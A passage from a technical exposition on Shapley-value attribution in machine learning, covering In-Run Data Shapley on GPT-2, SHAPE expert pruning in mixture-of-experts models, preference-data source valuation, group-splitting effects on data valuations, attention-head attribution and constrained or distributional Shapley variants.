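They tested the scores by editing networks while leaving about 99% or more of the filters intact. For a chosen behaviour, they compared each filter's average coefficient on the inputs they wanted to change with its average on other inputs, then ablated the filters with the largest differences. Ablating eight of ResNet-50's filters cut its accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left its overall accuracy unchanged. In a version that classified hair colour, ablating 26 filters raised accuracy from 47% to 85% on the group of people it had classified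 least accurately, but lowered overall test accuracy by 5%. Scores fitted to networks missing a twentieth of their filters can therefore guide changes to the deployed network, provided someone measures the result of each edit.

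## Coalitions that stay close to the actual model

Reweighting and linear fits select from the coalitions of an existing game. We can also define a different game in which every coalition is a small variation on something the actual system did. For training data, one such game uses a single weight update.

### One training step as a game

In-Run Data Shapley, which Wang and colleagues proposed as an alternative to retraining, scores examples while the model trains. A neural network learns through thousands of small updates, each based on a batch of examples. At step $t$, the weights are $w_t$, and $g_j$ is the gradient of the loss on example $j$, which points in the direction where that loss rises fastest. The update subtracts $\eta\sum_{j\in B}g_j$ from the weights, where $B$ is the batch and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

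The players at this step are the examples in the batch. The utility of a coalition $S$ is the fall in validation loss if only the examples in $S$ contribute to the update:

$$v_t(S)=\ell_{\text{val}}(w_t)-\ell_{\text{val}}\Big(w_t-\eta\sum_{j\in S}g_j\Big)$$

The paper's formulas use the opposite sign, so they give helpful examples negative scores, but its experiments discard examples with negative scores as harmful. With the sign used here, helpful examples get positive scores.

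The empty coalition leaves the model at $w_t$ and the full coalition takes it to $w_{t+1}$, so both produce models from the actual run. The other coalitions apply part of one small update. The model at $w_t$ gives the empty coalition a utility, so there is no need to invent one for having no data.

A batch of 16 examples already has 65,536 coalitions, but the updates are small enough to replace the loss with a Taylor expansion, which has exact Shapley values:

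1. To first order, the utility is $\eta\,g_{\text{val}}\cdot\sum_{j\in S}g_j$, where $g_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient of the validation loss. This is a sum of separate terms, one per example, so example $i$ scores $$\phi_i^{(t)}\approx\eta\,g_{\text{val}}\cdot g_i$$
2. The second-order version subtracts $\frac{\eta^2}{2}G_S^{\top}HG_S$ from the utility, where $G_S$ is the sum of the gradients in $S$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss. Multiplying this out gives one term per example and one per pair. The Shapley value splits each pair's term equally, so $$\phi_i^{(t)}\approx\eta\,g_{\text{val}}\cdot g_i-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_i^{\top}HG_B$$
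3. Examples outside the batch score zero at this step. By linearity, an example's final score is the sum of its scores over all steps.

The final scores add up to the total fall in validation loss over the run, apart from approximation error. For a small GPT-2 model, Wang and colleagues found that the first-order formula was generally within 10% of the true change in loss at each step, and the second-order formula within 4%.

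The extra term in the second-order formula lowers an example's score when other examples in the batch push the weights in the same direction. For instance, if the batch contains several copies of a text, they share the credit.

### Almost free for one kind of training

The first-order score needs the dot product of each example's gradient with the validation gradient. Computing every gradient separately would make training far slower. Wang and colleagues avoid this by using the structure of a linear layer, where one example's gradient is the outer product of its input $a$ and the gradient $b$ at the layer's output. The dot product of two such gradients is

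$$(a_1\cdot a_2)\,(b_1\cdot b_2)$$

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but this calculation uses only four vectors of length 1,000. Ordinary training already computes these vectors if the validation example goes through the network with the batch. The formula is slightly longer for text because each example has many positions.

In tests, training with first-order scores took about as long as training without them. Second-order scores roughly doubled the time. Both were more than 30 times as fast as the direct calculation.

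The validation data must be available before training starts, or the scores must be estimated from intermediate models saved during training. The fast formulas also assume plain stochastic gradient descent, but most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update. Wang and colleagues use the plain formulas as a substitute for these models, so the coalitions describe updates similar but not identical to the ones that built the model.

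### What the scores show about GPT-2

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the Pile, a large text collection, after removing its copyrighted parts. In one test, they scored training texts by how much they helped with a passage of mathematics. Papers from arXiv, a repository of scientific preprints, received far more credit than their share of the data would suggest. General web pages helped during the first few updates, then hurt, and finally had almost no effect. Retraining-based scores can't show this sequence because they only measure the finished models.

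Another test used rewritten versions of a training text, a Wikipedia article about a musician, as validation text. The table gives the original article's average rank among about 320,000 training texts. The influence function estimates leave-one-out effects from the final model, and BM25 measures overlap in wording.

| Validation text | In-Run, second order | Influence function | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
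| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32 | 39 | 1.6 |
| New text on a similar topic | 142 | 292 | 20,917 |

They conclude that copyright holders may deserve payment even when a model's output doesn't resemble their text. The ranks show that training on the article moved the model in a direction that helped with the new text. But the finished model might have been just as good without the article, because more than a hundred other texts ranked higher and it might have learned the same things from them.

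### Nothing left for the axioms to choose

Wang and colleagues justify using the Shapley value by its uniqueness. In the first-order game, however, an example adds the same amount to every coalition. Every semivalue is a weighted average of those amounts, so the example's Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out scores are equal. The paper acknowledges that the formula is also the same as the ideal version of TracIn, a 2020 method that traces how gradient descent changes the loss and does not use game theory.

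The second-order game leaves slightly more to decide. Let $a_i$ be what example $i$ adds on its own and $b_{ij}$ the extra effect of having both $i$ and $j$. With $n$ examples in the batch, a random coalition of $k$ others includes any particular one with probability $k/(n-1)$, so

$$\Delta_i(k)=a_i+\frac{k}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}b_{ij}$$

This is linear in $k$, so a semivalue depends only on its average coalition size. If its coalitions contain a fraction $p$ of the other examples on average, the score is $a_i+p\sum_{j\neq i}b_{ij}$. Shapley and Banzhaf values both have $p=1/2$, so they agree with each other and with any other semivalue that has the same average. All of them satisfy efficiency in these games, because each pair's interaction is split equally between its two members.

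For example, if a model has a single weight $w=1$ and a validation loss of $w^2/2$, an update on a batch of four examples that each lower $w$ by 0.1 reduces the loss by 0.32.

| Score | Each example | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First-order formula | 0.100 | 0.40 |
| Contribution to the empty coalition | 0.095 | 0.38 |
| Shapley and Banzhaf | 0.080 | 0.32 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.065 | 0.26 |

The steps here are unrealistically large. If each example lowered $w$ by 0.001, all the scores would agree to within 0.4%. When the coalitions are this close together, their weighting hardly matters, so the uniqueness theorem gives little reason to prefer one score over another. Defining the utility one step at a time matters more than the choice of weights.

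### The rest of the run stays fixed

Every $v_t$ starts from the checkpoint $w_t$ that training on the full dataset produced. The sum of the $v_t(S)$ is therefore not quite the change in loss from using only the examples in $S$ throughout training, although Wang and colleagues describe it that way. A run without some example would reach different checkpoints, and the examples it used later would have different effects.

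Two identical examples are enough to show the difference. Suppose the training loss and the validation loss are both $w^2/2$, and the model starts at $w=1$ and takes one step on each example with a learning rate of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.5 and then to 0.25.

| Measure | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| In-Run score | 0.375 | 0.094 |
| Rise in final loss if its step is skipped | 0.094 | 0.094 |
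| Shapley value with retraining | 0.234 | 0.234 |

The first example scores four times as much as its copy because it came first, even though the copy would have had most of the same effect without it. The second-order formula doesn't fix this, because it shares credit only within a batch. Across batches, the method uses only the order in which training happened to use the data. With a batch size of one, it doesn't average over coalitions at all.

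This doesn't break the symmetry axiom, because the two examples have different utilities in the step-by-step game. As with Sundararajan and Najmi's features, the axioms hold for the constructed game, but the user may have expected them to hold for something else.

An In-Run score therefore describes what happened in one run and can't be read as a forecast of what would happen if someone retrained the model without the example. One experiment suggests that it can still help with that forecast. Wang and colleagues scored a sample of about 10 billion tokens from the Pile, found that around 16% of the texts had negative second-order scores, and trained a new model without them. The new model reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps. Filtering by influence function also helped, though slightly less. Because the experiment removed about a sixth of the dataset at once, many individual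 scores could be wrong and the filtering could still help.

### Experts chosen by the router

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router selects a coalition of $k$ experts for each token in each expert layer. *SHAPE* uses these coalitions to decide which experts to delete. It runs the intact model on 25 examples of a task and records every combination of experts that the router selects, so every recorded coalition is one the model actually uses.

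The utility of a combination $A$ is the number of tokens for which the router chose it. This raises a difficulty, since the Shapley formula also needs the utility of $A$ without expert $i$, and the router never selects $k-1$ experts. SHAPE estimates this by counting the distinct recorded combinations that contain the remaining experts, then multiplying the count $N$ by a factor $\alpha_i$. The factor is the largest that keeps each estimate at or below the utility of the complete combination. The score of expert $i$ is the average of

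$$\frac{1}{k}\big(v(A)-\alpha_i N\big)$$

over all recorded combinations that include it.

A single rare combination can make the subtraction negligible. If an expert appears in three combinations, which the router chose 100, 40 and 1 times, with $N$ equal to 4, 3 and 5, the last one limits $\alpha_i$ to 1/5. The average before dividing by $k$ is then 46.2, instead of 47 without the subtraction. The score is close to the average frequency of the expert's combinations, which is different from how often the router uses the expert. For example, an expert used 1,000 times across 100 different combinations would average at most 10.

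Because $\alpha_i$ depends on the expert being removed, the same group of $k-1$ experts can have two different utilities. There is then no single function $v$ for the Shapley axioms to apply to. SHAPE says that it doesn't aim to recover exact Shapley values.

The pruning results are still good. The table shows average accuracy on seven benchmarks for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which scores 82.9% before pruning. EASY-EP is an earlier method that also uses examples of the task.

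| Method of choosing experts | 20% removed | 40% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.4% | 28.8% |
| How often the router uses them | 72.2% | 57.3% |
| EASY-EP | 82.4% | 79.1% |
| SHAPE | 82.4% | 81.3% |

SHAPE's lead over EASY-EP at 40% removal comes almost entirely from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. SHAPE's accuracy there is 67.7%, compared with 58.6% for the intact model and 53.1% for EASY-EP. On the other six benchmarks, SHAPE's average lead is 0.2 points. The results for a second model, GPT-OSS-20B, are inconsistent, with an average at 40% removal of 79.0% in one table and 77.5% in another.

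It is also unclear how much of the success is due to the formula. The paper's description of its experiments mentions a Monte Carlo estimate of Shapley values, which the formula doesn't need. SHAPE also has its own rule for selecting experts: in each layer, it keeps the smallest set that holds a given share of the layer's total score. Replacing this rule with a single ranking across layers lowered Qwen3's average at 40% removal from 81.3% to 80.5%, so the rule explains only a little of the gap to the simpler methods.

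Recorded combinations have a more basic limitation. If two experts can do the same job, the router may always pick one or the other, never both, so the records show that each is used but not that the model could manage with only one of them. Deleting 40% of the experts forces the router into combinations it never chose in the intact model, and the pruned model has to be run to see how well those work.

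### Nine sources instead of thousands of examples

Larger units make small coalitions more realistic, and there can be few enough of them for researchers to include every coalition. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* scores nine sources of preference data, which form 512 coalitions. Its results use the utilities of all 512, but the researchers trained separate models for only the nine single sources and calculated the others.

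The calculation relies on a property of some preference-training methods, whose loss depends only on how far the model's log-probabilities move from those of a reference model. Suppose training uses one source at a time, and each stage takes the previous stage's model as its reference. If every stage reaches its exact optimum and that optimum is unique, source $i$ changes the relative log-probabilities of two answers by the same amount wherever it comes in the sequence. The changes then add up. For a coalition $S$, a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$,

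$$\log\pi_S(y\mid x)=\log\pi_0(y\mid x)+\sum_{i\in S}\big[\log\pi_i(y\mid x)-\log\pi_0(y\mid x)\big]+c$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the base model, $\pi_i$ is the model trained on source $i$ alone, and $c$ is the same for all answers to the prompt.

Real training stops short of the optimum, so the researchers also trained some coalitions of three, six and nine sources in sequence. They compared how strongly the calculated and trained models preferred one answer over another. For four base models, the average difference was at most twice the difference between repeated training runs with new random seeds. This is reassuring about the preferences, but the researchers didn't compare the resulting Shapley values with values from 511 trained models, which would have required too much computation.

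To compute the utility, each coalition chose from a fixed set of candidate answers for each prompt, and a reward model scored the answer to which the coalition assigned the highest probability. Choosing a single answer creates interactions between sources even though their contributions to the log-probabilities add. If one answer leads another by 3 and two sources each shift the difference by 2 toward the second answer, neither source changes the choice alone, but together they do. The method can't capture interactions in the training itself, so two datasets that degrade the model only when it has been trained on both would look harmless.

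The scores also describe a model trained on one source after another. A developer who mixes all nine sources together, as is common, would need evidence that mixing gives a similar model.

### Splitting a group to raise its score

Treating each owner's dataset as one unit creates a problem that doesn't arise when examples are valued individually. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) shows that owners can often increase their total valuation by splitting their dataset into several units.

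Suppose owners A and B each hold two equal blocks of data, and accuracy rises by 60, 20, 10 and 5 points as blocks are added. If each owner counts as one unit, A and B score 47.5 each. If B registers its blocks under two names, A adds 80 points when it comes first, 30 when it joins one of B's blocks and 15 when it joins both. A's score is the average of these, so it falls to 41.7, and B's combined score rises to 53.3, although nobody's data changed. Lee and colleagues prove that splitting raises a group's expected total whenever the gains from extra data shrink by less and less, as they do here.

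Splitting a brand's training images into smaller groups can raise that brand's share of the credit. One experiment fine-tuned an image generator on 30 logos from each of four brands. Splitting the Google and Sprite sets into groups of 20 and 10 raised both brands' shares, and each then earned more than Vodafone for images the model produced when asked for a Vodafone logo. Grouping also affects the results when nobody is trying to manipulate them. Across seven ways of grouping the 442 patients in a diabetes dataset by sex, age and body mass index, young, middle-aged and old patients each came out as the most valuable age group at least once.

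To prevent this, Lee and colleagues add a fifth axiom requiring that a group's score not depend on how the other data are grouped. The only method that satisfies this axiom and group versions of the usual four is adding up the Shapley values of the individual examples in the group. With this method, young patients ranked first under every grouping.

But computing Shapley values for individual examples again means training models on only a handful of examples, which larger units had avoided. Lee and colleagues propose padding any coalition below a minimum size with uninformative examples, such as ones with randomly shuffled outcomes. For a linear regression with 100 variables and a minimum of 200 examples, a coalition of six would be padded with 194 shuffled ones.

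This makes the training run possible, and the utility changes gradually as real records replace the noise, but it doesn't make the model more like the deployed one. The analyst must also choose the minimum size, and Diehl and Wilson found that choices of this kind could change individual payouts considerably.

### Three parts of an attention head

One can similarly divide a small part of a network into a few units and leave the rest unchanged. An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from all positions, and uses the result to set how much of each position's value it passes on. *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) treats the query, key and value as three players.

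Absence here means taking the activations from a contrasting prompt. For "The capital of France is", the contrast might be "The capital of Italy is". The utility measures how far the head's output points in the direction that separates the two answers, Paris and Rome. There are only eight coalitions, so one can write out the query's score in full:

$$\phi_Q=\tfrac13[v(Q)-v(\emptyset)]+\tfrac16[v(QK)-v(K)]+\tfrac16[v(QV)-v(V)]+\tfrac13[v(QKV)-v(KV)]$$

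The full coalition is the head's normal behaviour on the first prompt, and the empty coalition is its normal behaviour on the second. The other six mix activations from these two real prompts, though there may be no prompt that produces the mixture. Because Saurez and colleagues measure the head's own output, an unusual mixture can't cause a collapse in later layers, as it can when a network loses thousands of units.

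They applied this to the GPT-2 heads that earlier researchers had identified as involved in completing a sentence with the right name. For heads that copy the correct name to the output, most of the credit went to the query. For heads that stop the model from repeating the wrong name, most went to the key. The scores separate heads with different known functions, which is a useful check on the method.

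The weights matter little in such a small game, since using Banzhaf's equal weights of 1/4 would change each score by only a twelfth of the three-way interaction. The choice of contrasting prompt matters much more. A component that does the same thing for France and Italy gets no credit, even if the model couldn't answer either question without it. This is appropriate for explaining why the model says Paris and not Rome, but not for deciding which components one can safely delete.

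### Allowing only some orders

Game theorists have also studied games in which some coalitions can't form. For training, one natural restriction is the order of the data. If a model always learns from pretraining data before fine-tuning data, there is no reason to consider coalitions that include fine-tuning examples without the pretraining data.

*The Shapley value for cooperative games under precedence constraints* (Faigle and Kern, 1992) allows a coalition only if it contains everything that must come before its members. Each unit's score is its average marginal contribution over the permitted orders. If ten units must all come before ten others, this leaves 2,047 coalitions instead of about a million.

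The usual symmetry axiom no longer determines the scores, because swapping two units may produce a forbidden coalition. Faigle and Kern replace it with an axiom about the unanimity games from the uniqueness proof. In the unanimity game for a permitted coalition $T$, a coalition is worth 1 if it contains every member of $T$ and 0 otherwise. The axiom requires each member's share to be proportional to the number of permitted orders in which it arrives last among the members of $T$. Together with linearity, efficiency and the null-player condition, this axiom again determines the scores uniquely.

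In the three-unit game, suppose C is pretraining data and must come first. Only the orders C, A, B and C, B, A remain, so A and B score 1/2 each and C scores 0. If C must come last instead, it scores 1 and the others score 0. The constraint doesn't change the utility of any permitted coalition, but it moves all the credit to the unit that completes the system. If these scores determine what data suppliers are paid, the suppliers are likely to dispute the order.

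Asymmetric Data Shapley, which Zheng, Chang and colleagues proposed in 2024, averages only over orders in which earlier groups of training examples come before later ones, and keeps symmetry only within each group. Later coalitions are more realistic because they contain all the earlier data. The first group still has to be built up from an empty training set, unless one treats it as a single unit.

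Myerson's *Graphs and Cooperation in Games* (1977) restricts coalitions by links instead of order. Units can cooperate only if a chain of links within the coalition connects them, and a coalition that falls into separate parts is worth the sum of what those parts are worth. Myerson's value is the Shapley value of this modified game. Two conditions determine it: the scores in each connected part of the whole graph must add up to what that part is worth, and removing a link must change the scores of the two units it joined by the same amount.

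If A is linked to both B and C but B and C aren't linked, then B and C can no longer produce anything without A. The scores become 1/2 for A, 1/2 for C and 0 for B. This approach could suit hospitals that share data only with certain partners. It suits neurons less well, even though their connections already form a graph, because two disconnected fragments of a network don't produce two accuracies that can be meaningfully added.

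Neither restriction requires a coalition to be nearly full, since a single linked pair of neurons is connected but far from a working network. One could enforce this by choosing $m$ units at random, keeping all the others in place, and calculating Shapley values for the chosen units. The values in each of these games satisfy the four axioms and divide up the loss from removing all $m$ units. But averaging a unit's score over many random choices gives its average marginal contribution at the $m$ largest coalition sizes, which is the δ-Shapley value with its band moved to those sizes. Leave-one-out is the case $m=1$, so this approach also brings back the difficulty of measuring small effects near the full dataset.

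### Redrawing the other examples

Distributional Shapley changes the coalitions in a different way. Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020), in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, wanted a score that doesn't depend on which other examples happen to be in the dataset. They draw a size $k$ between 0 and $m-1$ with equal probability, draw $k$ fresh examples from the population, and measure how much the example $z$ improves a model trained on them:

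$$\nu(z)=\mathbb{E}_{k,S}\big[v(S\cup\{z\})-v(S)\big]$$

This is the ordinary Data Shapley value of $z$ averaged over random datasets of $m$ examples that include it. It can be used to price a record before a buyer adds it to any dataset, and an unusual collection of other records can't distort it. Coalition sizes are still weighted equally, so small training sets have as much influence as before. The largest coalitions are also further from the deployed model than in ordinary Data Shapley, because they contain different examples from those it was trained on.
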